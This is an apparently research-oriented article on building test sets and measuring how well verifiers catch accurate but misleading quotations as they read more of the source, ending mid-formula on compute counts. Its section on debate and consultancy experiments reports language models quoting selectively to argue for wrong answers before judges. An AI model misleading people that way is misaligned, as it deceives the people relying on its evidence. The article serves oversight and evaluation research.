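# Measuring how detection of misleading quotations improves with the amount of context read

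## How an accurate quotation misleads, and how a verifier checks it

A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead, because the surrounding text qualifies, reverses or reframes the quoted words. This is an old problem in journalism and scholarship, and it now also arises with AI systems that answer questions and offer quotations as evidence. One remedy is a verifier, which is a language model or a pipeline of several model calls that reads the text around a quotation and judges whether the quotation still supports its claim. Reading more text takes more time and money, so anyone who builds a verifier needs to know how many more misleading quotations it catches as it reads more, and when further reading stops being worthwhile.

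In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had the language model GPT-4 answer queries by joining exact quotations from web pages. When asked about the right to property under the Indian constitution, it replied, "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The cited page contains these exact words but doesn't assert them. They are one of two numbered statements in an exam exercise that asks students to work out which are correct. The statement happens to be correct under Indian law.

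An accurate quotation that seems to support a claim which the full source does not support is a misleading excerpt. A faithful excerpt supports its claim both alone and in the full source. Two probabilities make the difference precise. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the source. An excerpt misleads when

P(S | q) is high and P(S | q, t) is low,

that is, when the claim is likely given the quotation and unlikely given the quotation together with its source. S has to be a statement about what the source bears out, or the exam case slips through: the page does not make the legal claim unlikely, it only gives no reason to believe it. Worledge and colleagues trained their annotators on a test that settles such cases, which is to ask whether one could truthfully say "according to this source, S".

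### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The two probabilities come from Ought, a research organisation that published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in 2020. Ought wanted to know whether people who each see only a small piece of an argument can together tell a sound argument from an unsound one. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then built a tree of evidence, with subclaims under the claim and quotations from the review under each subclaim. To undermine each step, a second expert added rebuttals, which were also quotations.

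The judges never saw the review. Some saw a subclaim with 200 characters of supporting quotation and 200 characters of rebuttal. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and had to assume that the subclaims were true. Each judge estimated the probability that the step they saw held. For each step, Ought compared a chosen percentile of the judges' answers with a threshold, and it rejected the whole claim if any step failed.

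Of 51 trees, 49 had at least four judgments for every step, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Without any evidence the judges were at chance, with a median probability of 50% for true and false claims alike. With the evidence, at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, they accepted 9 of the false claims and rejected 12 of the true ones. (The accuracy figures that Ought gives for the same setting fit 8 false claims better than 9.)

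When Ought's researchers reviewed the errors, they found many false claims that seemed more than 60% likely given a short quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole review. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the remarks that suggest this, such as a mention that one activist is a college graduate, are too spread out to fit in a short quotation.

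A 200-character rebuttal was often too short to undo the false impression. Sometimes a passage of perhaps 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was scattered through the review, which might be 5,000 characters long, or about 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that language models process, each roughly four characters). A verifier allowed to read only a little extra text would catch the 300-character cases but miss the scattered ones.

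These lengths are the researchers' impressions from reading the reviews. No judge saw 300 characters or the full text, so the experiment did not measure how fast detection improves between those points. Out-of-context quotations also do not account for most of the 9 accepted claims. Ought lists ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause in only 3 of them, while in 8 the judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. The same expert usually wrote both the claim and its evidence, and Ought chose its thresholds after seeing the data. The experiment contributes a usable definition and a plausible reason to expect that some corrections are close to the quotation and others are far away.

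### Why matching the words is not enough

Software can confirm almost instantly that a quotation is verbatim, and for some years designers relied on that check. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answered questions and attached a quotation to each answer. While the model was quoting, the software allowed it to produce only exact strings from the retrieved documents, so it could not misquote them.

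Menick and colleagues nevertheless listed misleading or cherry-picked quotations among the system's limitations, giving the example of a study cited without the later studies that failed to replicate it. Those later studies are outside the quoted source, so reading more of the source would not reveal them. A result closer to the present problem comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of the model's answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, the model answered that they burn them. It quoted a description of a fireman with that job from a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, and only the page's title showed that the description was fictional. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the answer was untrue, so part of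 the gap comes from a generous reading of "supported".

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a looser string match to check quotations. In its debates, two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. A tool converted the quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation from both, and marked the quotation as verified if it then appeared in the story. Judges were less accurate in a variant without quotations, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

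The string match did not stop selective quotation. In another variant, a single model, the consultant, argued for one answer with no opponent, and that answer was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that in 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from the consultant. Often the consultant had quoted passages that seemed to fit its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. A string match passes every such quotation, and would even pass a question quoted without its question mark, because it ignores punctuation.

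Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the same kind of check. On questions about an article, model judges who followed a debate did better than judges with neither the debate nor the article, but no better than judges who were just given the full article. So verified extracts did not replace reading the source, even when an opponent could contest them. The models in all three studies are old, and a current judge would make fewer mistakes, but string matching would have the same limit because it doesn't check the surrounding text.

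### The ways in which excerpts mislead

The way a quotation misleads matters for measurement because it affects how far a verifier has to read to find the correcting text, the passage that shows the quotation is misleading.

An accurate excerpt can mislead when a word in it refers to text that was left out. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) examines summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave their rubbish behind, and that an Indian army team therefore planned to collect it. A summary kept the sentence about failure, left out the one about rubbish, and continued with "That's why an experienced climbing group", which made the failures appear to be the reason for the expedition. The omitted sentence comes just before "That's why" in the article, so a verifier would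 need very little context to find the real reason.

An excerpt can also mislead by breaking the discourse, the links between one statement and the next. Another summary of the same article put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which suggests that they died cleaning up. In the article, they died trying to reach the summit. Quotations with an ellipsis can mislead in the same way.

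Reported or hypothetical speech reads as an assertion when the quotation leaves out the text that frames it. The exam statement about Indian property law and the fireman case are both examples. The framing text may be right beside the quotation, as the exam question was, or only in the document's title, which a window centred on the quotation will not include.

Finally, an excerpt can lose a qualification. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an invented sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, where one speaker's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. Quoted alone, "John Smith's support for government regulations" suggests a general political position, though Smith may oppose regulation of healthcare or AI. Qualifications can appear anywhere in a document, and in a scientific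 paper they are often in a limitations section, many pages from the result they qualify.

How common these problems are depends heavily on what one counts. Zhang and colleagues found at least one problem in 30.3% of 1,600 summaries, but most were words missing their context, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to (15.4% of summaries) or a linking word with nothing to link to (10.7%). References that pointed to the wrong thing appeared in 3.9%, and false connections between statements in 1.1%. Worledge and colleagues counted a citation as a failure only if the source supported none of the claims in the sentence. They found 3 failures among 1,383 quoted citations, all of them quotations out of context. Misleading excerpts may thus be very rare when a system quotes in good faith from relevant pages, but a system that argues for an assigned answer, like the consultants in the debate experiments,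 has a strong incentive to produce them often.

### When missing context matters

Every quotation leaves something out, so a verifier that flagged every omission would flag every quotation. A verifier therefore needs a rule for which omissions matter. For automated fact-checking, Metropolitansky and Larson propose treating missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict from true to false or from false to true.

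Their example of a harmless gap is a claim that "the court" stopped the Florida recount in a divided ruling and so helped George W. Bush become president. The court is unnamed, but it can only be the United States Supreme Court, and a fact-checker would reach the same verdict with or without the name.

To apply the rule, they compare a claim with a second version that includes as much of its context as possible. They collect evidence for each version separately and check whether it supports that version. If only one version is supported, the missing context mattered. If the verdicts agree, it usually didn't, except in cases where the reasons for the verdicts also count. For example, a fact-checker might take the claim that Miller has been described as an architect from a sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of an immigration policy. A search could confirm that claim with a page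 about a John Miller who designs buildings. Both versions would be supported, but the fact-checker would cite a page about the wrong man.

The same rule applies to quotations, except that a verifier of excerpts keeps the claim fixed and varies how much of the source it reads, instead of searching for outside evidence as Metropolitansky and Larson do. If reading the surrounding text doesn't change the verdict on the claim, leaving that text out was harmless.

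### The verifier's procedure

In an invented example, a town council publishes a twelve-page report on a trial of new street lamps. A newspaper claims that, according to the report, the lamps reduced burglary, and quotes the sentence "Burglaries fell by 18 per cent in the streets with the new lamps." Eleven sentences later, the report reads, "Burglaries fell by the same amount in the streets that kept the old lamps, so the trial gives no evidence of an effect."

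1. The verifier locates the quotation in the source. String matching is the right tool for this step. If it finds no match, the quotation is inaccurate, which is a different fault.
2. It judges the claim on the quotation alone. Suppose it puts the probability that the report supports the newspaper's claim at 0.85. Had the figure been low, the newspaper would have had weak evidence, but the excerpt would not have created a false impression.
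3. It widens the text. The stretch of source around the excerpt that the verifier receives is the window, stated as a number of sentences or tokens on each side.
4. It judges the same claim again, now with the window in view.
5. It flags the excerpt if the support has gone, and otherwise passes it or widens the text once more.

With a window of three sentences on each side, the verifier reads about the model of lamp and the dates of the trial. The probability stays at 0.85, and the misleading excerpt passes. With fifteen sentences on each side, the window includes the comparison with the old lamps, the probability drops to 0.05, and the verifier flags the excerpt. If the comparison had been in an appendix, the verifier would have needed a far larger window or a way to search beyond it.

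Even when the window includes the correcting sentence, the model may pass the excerpt because it overlooks the sentence or fails to connect it to the claim. More text also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the newspaper had instead quoted the report's finding that the new lamps use less electricity, and the nearby text mentioned that the council took its readings in winter. That detail does not undermine the claim, so the verifier would be wrong to flag the quotation because of it.

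### Recall, false alarms and the curve

Recall is the share of misleading excerpts that the verifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of faithful excerpts that it flags. Neither figure means much alone, since a verifier can get perfect recall by flagging every excerpt and a false positive rate of zero by flagging none.

Ought's figures need care here, because Ought uses the same words the other way round. Its "recall" is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and its "false positive" is a false claim that got through. Its results can still serve as an illustration, with rejection of a false claim standing in for a correct flag, although not every false claim in the experiment rested on a misleading excerpt:

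| Ought's setting | False claims rejected (recall of a verifier) | True claims rejected (false positive rate of a verifier) | "Recall" as Ought reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile, threshold 50% | 16 of 25 (64%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 0.50 |
| 1st percentile, threshold 23% | 24 of 25 (96%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 0.42 |

The share of false claims caught rises from 64% to 96% between the two rows, although the judges read nothing new. Ought changed only how it combined their answers and where it set the cutoff. Any comparison between a small window and a large one can mislead in the same way. If the larger window makes a model more likely to flag any claim, true or false, recall rises without any better understanding of the source.

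The curve that measures the value of context therefore plots recall against the amount read, which can be measured in window size, tokens or requests for more text. Every point uses the same excerpts and claims and has the same false positive rate. An ideal verifier would miss the invented lamp excerpt with any window shorter than eleven sentences and catch it with any window of eleven or more. The curve for a whole test set adds up many such changes from missed to caught, so its shape depends on how far each excerpt is from the text that corrects it. The builders of the test set have to label that distance.

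## Building the test set and measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate

Drawing this curve requires a test set of misleading and faithful excerpts, each with a claim and the complete source. Every misleading excerpt must also have a distance label, which is the size of the smallest window a reader needs to see that the source does not support the claim.

The faithful excerpts should come from the same documents as the misleading ones. If the misleading excerpts came from tabloids and the faithful ones from medical journals, a verifier could tell them apart by style without checking any claim. The two groups should also match in length, position within the document and how their claims are worded. Some faithful excerpts should have a caveat nearby that doesn't make them misleading. Otherwise, a verifier that flags any excerpt near a caveat would look better than it is. Annotators have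 to read the whole source for faithful excerpts too, since an excerpt that looks faithful after ten sentences may turn out to be misleading after two hundred.

Running the verifier with no window is a useful check on the finished test set. It then has only the claim and the quotation, so a threshold that flags 5% of the faithful excerpts should flag about 5% of the misleading ones. If it flags 30% of the misleading ones, the wording reveals which excerpts are misleading, or the model memorized the source during training. Either fault raises recall at the start of the curve and makes context look less valuable than it is.

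### Finding the smallest sufficient window

Each excerpt needs at least two annotators, because someone who has read the whole source can no longer judge what a small window of it conveys. The first reads the full document and decides whether it supports the claim. The second starts from the quotation and reads outwards.

1. The second annotator sees the claim and the quotation, and estimates the probability that the source supports the claim. If the estimate is already low, the quotation creates no false impression and the excerpt leaves the set.
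2. The annotator sees one more sentence on each side and estimates again, repeating this until the estimate falls below a level fixed in advance, such as 0.2. The number of sentences on each side at that point is the distance label.
3. The annotator marks the sentences that changed the estimate, then reads to the end of the document in case a later passage restores the claim.
4. A new reader judges the claim against the document with the marked sentences deleted. If the claim still fails, the document corrects the excerpt in more than one place, and the annotators record the other places too.

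For the street-lamp excerpt, the estimate stays at 0.85 up to ten sentences of context and drops sharply at the eleventh, so the label is 11. Adding one sentence at a time is slow when the correction is far from the excerpt. The second annotator can instead add larger blocks, then go sentence by sentence only within the block where the estimate fell, with a fresh reader if necessary.

Translation researchers have used a similar method to measure how much context translators need. In *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Castilho, Popović and Way (2020) showed 300 isolated English sentences to speakers of 18 languages. For 107 of the sentences, more than 40% of participants said they could not translate with confidence. The researchers discarded 12 of these and showed the remaining 95 with the two preceding sentences, and 22 still failed the same test. Some of the 22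 may not have needed more context, because participants often blamed unknown words or faulty English. Annotators of excerpts should likewise record why more context did not change an estimate. The number of problem cases also depends on the 40% cut-off. Very few sentences drew agreement above 80%, so a stricter cut-off would have left far fewer.

The correcting text can be on either side of the quotation, or in several places. In *How Much Context Span is Enough?*, Castilho (2022) recorded the location of the shortest context sufficient to resolve each of 1,353 ambiguities in 60 documents for translation into Portuguese. It came before the ambiguous sentence in 67% of cases and after it in 22%. In 6% the translator needed the whole text, and in 1% the answer was outside the document. The rest needed text on both sides or could be resolved from either side. These proportions describe ambiguous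 words and will not carry over to misleading quotations, but the same location categories would work for both.

The median distance was 2 sentences, but the mean was 9.7. A single play script raised the mean for literary texts from about 9 sentences to 30.5. Anyone building a test set should therefore report the whole distribution of distances, preferably in tokens as well as sentences.

When a reader needs several passages together, the annotator marks all of them, and the farthest one determines the label. This would apply to the scattered remarks about the activists in Ebert's film review. If the impression only builds up over the full text, the label is "whole document". The annotator should mark titles and headings separately, because a designer can give a verifier the title at every window size while adding little text.

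Sometimes the source does not contain the information needed to correct a misleading impression. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a dataset of public messages that fact-checkers have examined, describes a post with accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden years. The post implies that the two presidents' policies explain the figures, and leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes. A quotation from that post would not count as a misleading excerpt, because the full post gives the same impression. The builders should list such cases separately and report how many there are, but exclude them from the recall figure.

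Annotators will disagree about distances. For *Decontextualization* (2021), annotators read sentences in their Wikipedia pages and judged whether each could be made to stand alone. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51 among experts and 0.30 among crowd workers, some of whom interpreted "stand alone" loosely. It is therefore worth having two people independently widen the context for each misleading excerpt. Where their labels differ, a third person can decide, and the report can show the curve under both sets of labels.

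The invented example now grows from one excerpt to a test set of 300 misleading and 300 faithful excerpts from the same documents. All the corrections are inside the sources, at these distances:

| Smallest sufficient window (sentences on each side) | Misleading excerpts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 120 | 120 (40%) |
| 3 to 10 | 75 | 195 (65%) |
| 11 to 50 | 60 | 255 (85%) |
| More than 50 | 45 | 300 (100%) |

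The street-lamp excerpt is one of the 60 in the third row. A window of ten sentences on each side contains the correcting text for 195 excerpts, and the verifier has to read further for the other 105.

### Natural, edited and adversarial cases

Builders can collect misleading excerpts that writers have published, construct them by editing, or have an adversary choose them. Published excerpts show what a verifier would meet in use, but they are slow to find, and builders can't control how far each one is from the context that shows it is misleading.

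The dataset closest to misleading quotations comes from Korean news. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) covers headline quotations that change what the speaker meant. In one example, an expert said, "If we do not maintain our fiscal health, we may end up like Greece". The headline read "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon", turning a conditional warning into a forecast. Trained annotators labelled 814 such quotations and 786 that were reworded but kept their meaning. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.93 on 200 articles.

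This is still a different task. Song and colleagues dropped every article whose body contained the headline quotation word for word, because string matching could find those. That would exclude verbatim quotations that mislead. Their classifier also compares the headline only with other quotations in the article, so there is no window of context to vary. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.77, but recall at a chosen false positive rate can't be calculated from that score. The classifier raised false alarms on headlines that joined two quotations from the article, such as a complaint about prison-like conditions and another about poor food, which shows that the support for a faithful excerpt can be scattered too.

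Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, built a set of 6,000 real news previews, each a headline with an image, and labelled half of them misleading. GPT-4.1 interpreted the preview alone, then the full article, and judged whether the article substantially changed the impression. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the process, and the researchers kept only the previews on which the two models agreed, about 84% of them. Three human annotators agreed with 94% of the labels in the test set, but they saw the model's judgment before giving their own, which may have inflated the agreement. The filter also removed borderline previews, so a verifier would probably do worse on unfiltered news.

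A preview can mislead through its image as well as its words, and its headline need not be a quotation. The tested models always received the full article, so the results don't show how window size affects detection. But the problem is very similar, because 323 of the 500 misleading test previews left out background or conditions. Annotators could add distance labels to these articles to test the effect of context.

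Editing gives the builder more control. An editor can move one excerpt's correcting sentence 2, 10 or 50 sentences away, so that only the distance changes. But the moved sentence may stand out from its new surroundings and be easier to notice than a natural one. Other edits alter the reference instead of the source, such as changing legal citations to point to the wrong page (discussed later under model size).

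*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related test with 959 multiple-choice questions. One asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25, and gives the model a true statement that the wage was $5.15 on the same date in 1998. The paper tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Among questions the models had answered correctly without help, true statements about the wrong year, place or entity led them to the matching wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. This fell to 0.9% when the models also received the statement with the right answer.

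MisleadQA scores which answer a model chooses, whereas a verifier has to flag misleading excerpts. The model also doesn't need to search for the information that exposes the mismatch, such as the year, because it is in the misleading statement itself. A side experiment on 200 of the questions is closer to a verifier's task. The models judged whether each statement applied to the question, and rejected 62.4% of the out-of-scope statements and none of the correct ones. This resembles a recall of 62% at a false positive rate of zero, but the short statements are far easier to check than a long document.

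An adversary searches a document for the quotation most likely to deceive. None of the three datasets contains quotations chosen this way. (Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored model responses when they selected questions.) The consultants in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments came closest, since they quoted selectively to support a wrong answer. To build adversarial excerpts, one can give a model a false claim about a document and ask for verbatim quotations that make the claim look true, then keep those that convince people who see only the quotation.

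Builders should not select excerpts by checking which ones the verifier under test misses with a small window. Some of those misses are chance errors that a second run would catch, so recall would rise at the next window even if the extra text were useless. MisleadQA shows how much selection can matter. In its 200-question subset, out-of-scope statements misled the models on 27.7% of the questions they had answered correctly once without context, but on 18.4% of those they had answered correctly under three different orderings of the options. Requiring three correct answers removes lucky guesses, though it also changes the mix of questions.

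### Recall needs a false positive rate beside it

A model that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Accuracy can mislead too. In Li and colleagues' test, the older model LLaVA-7B passed every preview and still scored 50% accuracy, because half of the previews were fine. Two versions of a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, had the same recall, each catching 76% of the misleading previews. But the version that reasons at length before answering wrongly flagged 19% of the other previews, while the version without that reasoning wrongly flagged 4%.

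A change in recall can also mislead when the model stays the same. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B for this task to make OMGuard. When they removed the images, its recall fell from 88% to 82%, and they concluded that the images are essential. But its false positive rate also fell, from 16% to 9%, and its average accuracy across the two classes stayed at about 86%, so removing the images seems mostly to have raised the model's threshold for flagging.

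Precision, the share of flags that are correct, does not solve this, because it depends on how common misleading excerpts are. On the balanced test set, Qwen3-VL-8B had a precision of 89%, with 42% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If one excerpt in a hundred were misleading, the same rates would give a precision of about 8%. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on how common misleading excerpts are, as long as the excerpts are of the same kind. Where misleading excerpts are rare, even a 5% false positive rate may be too high, and the builder should choose a lower one.

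### Resetting the threshold at every window

A verifier's score for an excerpt is one minus its estimated probability that the source supports the claim. The street-lamp excerpt scores 0.15 with three sentences of context on each side and 0.95 with fifteen. The verifier flags an excerpt when its score is above a threshold, and a builder who wants a 5% false positive rate has to find the threshold that produces it.

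That threshold will differ with the window size, because extra text also raises the scores of some faithful excerpts. As a hypothetical example, a threshold of 0.5 might flag 5% of faithful excerpts when the detector reads three sentences on each side and 12% when it reads fifty.

The builder sets the threshold on a calibration set, a separate collection of faithful excerpts from documents that do not appear in the test. For a window w:

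t(w) = the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the calibration excerpts

recall(w) = misleading test excerpts scoring above t(w) ÷ all misleading test excerpts

With 400 calibration excerpts, the threshold is the 21st highest score, which leaves 20 excerpts above it. The builder repeats this for every window, model and prompt, because a change of instructions can make a model more cautious. When Wang and colleagues told their models to use only applicable context and otherwise abstain, out-of-scope statements misled them half as often. But when the models had only the correct statement, they answered correctly 91.3% of the time, down from 98.7%.

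If the builder picked the threshold on the test set, the false positive rate would be exactly 5% and look more certain than it is. With a threshold set on separate data, the rate on the test set will miss the target somewhat. Even a perfect threshold would flag anywhere from about 8 to 22 of the 300 faithful excerpts by chance. The builder should report the actual rate next to the recall for each window, without adjusting the threshold to reach 5%. If there are too few documents for a separate set, the builder can divide them into five groups, set the threshold on four, measure on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used for measurement.

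Language models often give round probabilities such as 0.9, so many excerpts get the same score and no threshold gives a false positive rate of exactly 5%. If the provider reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no", the builder can use those as scores instead, since they usually differ more from one excerpt to another. Otherwise, the builder can choose the highest false positive rate below 5% that is possible for every window and use it for all of them.

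### When the verifier answers only yes or no

Some verifiers return only a verdict, without a score. The builder can run such a verifier several times on the same excerpt, with some randomness in its answers, and use the share of runs that flag the excerpt as the score. Ten runs give eleven possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the builder can then set a threshold as before. This takes ten times as much reading, and it fails if the verifier makes the same mistakes on every run. If the verifier flags 8% of faithful excerpts on all ten runs, no threshold gives a 5% false positive rate, because any threshold low enough to flag anything flags at least that 8%.

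The alternative is d-prime, which combines the two rates from a single set of verdicts:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645. A verifier that flags misleading and faithful excerpts equally often has a d-prime of 0. The formula can't be used when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of excerpts flagged and 1 to the total, so 0 false alarms in 300 becomes 0.5 in 301.

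The formula assumes that the verifier's evidence follows a normal distribution for each class, with the same variance in both. Under these assumptions, d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and it doesn't depend on the verifier's threshold. Recall at a false positive rate of 5% is then the proportion of a standard normal distribution below d′ − 1.645.

Li and colleagues' published rates show how this can be useful and dangerous. The "labels only" model in the table is the same 8-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts without explanations. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

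| Model | Recall | False positive rate | d-prime | Implied recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 1.44 | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% | 1.02 | 27% |
| Labels only | 75% | 7% | 2.15 | 69% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% | 2.17 | 70% |

OMGuard and the model trained on verdicts have nearly the same d-prime, so OMGuard's higher recall comes from flagging more items. Li and colleagues instead took it as a sign that training on explanations teaches a model more than training on verdicts. D-prime also reverses the order of the first two models, ranking the reasoning version lower.

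That reversal depends on the equal-variance assumption, which is doubtful here. Suppose instead that Qwen3-VL-8B always flags some misleading previews and flags the rest only as often as it flags faithful ones. To catch 42% at a false positive rate of 5%, it must recognise about 39% of misleading previews. If its threshold were then loosened until its false positive rate reached 32%, like the reasoning version's, it would catch only about 58%, well below the 71% in the table. Under equal variance it would catch about 83%. We can't tell which assumption is right from a detection rate and a false positive rate alone.

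In tests of window size, d-prime can change with the threshold even when the verifier stays the same. At a small window, some misleading excerpts appear with the text that corrects them and others look exactly like faithful ones, so the misleading class has a wider spread of scores. Suppose the window contains the correcting text for half of the misleading excerpts, and the verifier catches 95% of those at a false positive rate of 5%. Its overall d-prime is 1.64. Loosening the same verifier's threshold to a false positive rate of 20% lowers d-prime to 1.09. D-prime is therefore safest for comparing settings with similar false positive rates. When the rates are far apart, repeated sampling is worth the extra runs because it measures recall at the chosen rate directly.

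### Paired comparisons and intervals

Each window should face the same 600 excerpts with the same claims. If different windows had different excerpts, a harder batch could cancel or imitate the effect of reading more. Pairing also makes differences more precise. Let b be the number of misleading excerpts that only the larger window caught, c the number that only the smaller one caught, and n the total. Then:

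difference in recall = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For instance, if b is 40, c is 10 and n is 300, recall rises by 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 4.5 points either way. With two separate samples of 300 and recalls near 50% and 60%, the margin on the difference would be about 8 points. The builder should save the verdict on every excerpt, since b and c cannot be calculated from the two recall figures.

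Single proportions need intervals too. The Wilson interval suits rates near zero, where the familiar "plus or minus" interval can extend below 0%. For a share p of n excerpts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In the invented example, suppose the verifier wrongly flags 15 of the 300 faithful excerpts, or 5%. The confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 8.1%, so a verifier with a true rate of 8% could plausibly have produced this result. Estimates for smaller groups are much less certain. A recall near 50% has a margin of about 6 points over all 300 misleading excerpts, but about 14 points over the 45 whose correction is more than fifty sentences away. If these distant corrections matter most, the builder should collect more of them than a random sample would contain.

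The Wilson interval wrongly treats excerpts from the same document as independent. A report full of hedges, for example, may set off several false alarms. The usual solution is to bootstrap by document. A program draws documents at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, takes all the excerpts from each one, and recalculates recall and the false positive rate. It uses the same sample of documents for every window, which keeps the comparison paired. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each repetition should also resample the calibration documents and reset the thresholds, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the thresholds.

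Wang and colleagues did this with 10,000 draws over 489 clusters of related questions, using the same draws for all models and conditions. They then repeated it with 132 larger groups, which also joined questions that shared source documents. In one of their main results, false statements misled the models 46 percentage points more often than out-of-scope ones. The interval for this difference was 42 to 50 points with the clusters and 30 to 57 points with the larger groups. The estimated effect of statement order, under one point, was distinguishable from zero only with the clusters. News articles that share an agency report, or papers by the same team, also need to be grouped, so the builder has to record where each document came from while collecting it.

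## Counting and reporting what the verifier spends

The curve plots recall at a fixed false positive rate against the resources the verifier used to reach that recall. Possible measures of those resources are window size, tokens, retrieval calls, model size, arithmetic operations, money and waiting time. The choice of measure can change which of two verifiers looks better.

### Window size and tokens read

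Window size is a good way to measure how much context a judgment needs, because it means the same thing for every model. But it doesn't show well how much compute the verifier uses, since the model also reads its instructions and may read the same window several times.

In the invented example, a sentence has 25 tokens, the excerpt has 50, and the instructions and claim together take up 300. A window of w sentences on each side adds 50w tokens, so one call reads

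350 + 50w input tokens.

Windows of 0, 2, 10 and 50 sentences on each side therefore use 350, 450, 850 and 2,850 input tokens. The documents are 10,000 tokens long, so reading a whole one takes 10,300, counting the excerpt as part of the document. Widening the window from two sentences to ten multiplies the surrounding text by five but less than doubles the input tokens, because the instructions take up most of a small prompt.

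These figures assume that the excerpt has enough text on both sides. If the excerpts were spread evenly through the documents, some fifty-sentence windows would run past the beginning or the end, and the average would be about 2,690 tokens instead of 2,850. Logging the tokens used by each call is safer than calculating them from the window size.

Tokens read are all the input tokens that the model processes for one excerpt, summed over its k calls:

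tokens read = I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₖ

Suppose three verifiers all end with a window of ten sentences on each side. The first reads that window once, for 850 tokens. The second starts from the bare excerpt and adds one sentence on each side at a time, which takes eleven calls and 6,600 tokens. The third gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so the builder runs it ten times to get a score, for 8,500 tokens. A chart with window size on the horizontal axis would put all three at the same position on that axis.

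Retrieval calls, the requests that fetch further text, are a useful axis for a verifier that searches. But one call might return a single sentence and another a whole chapter. The count also hides rereading. If a verifier starts with a prompt of b tokens, fetches a tokens at each of k retrieval calls, and sends everything it has so far back to the model each time, then

tokens read = (k + 1)b + a·k(k + 1)/2.

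With b = 350, a = 400 and k = 5, the last prompt is 2,350 tokens long, but the verifier has read 8,100 tokens across all prompts. Doubling the number of retrieval calls to ten raises the total to 25,850.

Output tokens need their own count, with reasoning tokens shown separately where the provider discloses them. A bare verdict might take 20 output tokens, while a model that reasons before answering may write a thousand or more, even when it reads very little context. Providers usually include reasoning tokens in the output total and cached tokens in the input total, so adding them again would count them twice.

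### Arithmetic operations

A token costs more to process in a large model than in a small one, and model size alone says nothing about how many tokens the model reads. Counting arithmetic operations combines the two. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and for each token the model multiplies by nearly every parameter once and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added a term for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in its context. For a prompt of T tokens, their formula gives

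operations ≈ 2NT + 2LdT²,

where N is the number of parameters without the embedding table, L is the number of layers and d is the width of the model. The attention term grows with the square of the prompt, but in the designs that Kaplan and colleagues studied it stays relatively small until T approaches 12d.

Suppose the verifier is a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Reading the ten-sentence window takes about 13.8 trillion operations, of which attention accounts for about 1%. Reading the whole document takes about 193 trillion, of which attention accounts for 14%. The whole document has 12 times as many tokens as the window and takes 14 times as many operations to read.

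Published counts follow different conventions. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a study of models that interpret heart recordings, uses 4LdT² for the attention term of the prompt. This counts every pair of tokens, whereas 2LdT² fits a model in which each token attends only to the ones before it. For n output tokens, the same study adds

2Nn + 4Ld(nT + n(n − 1)/2),

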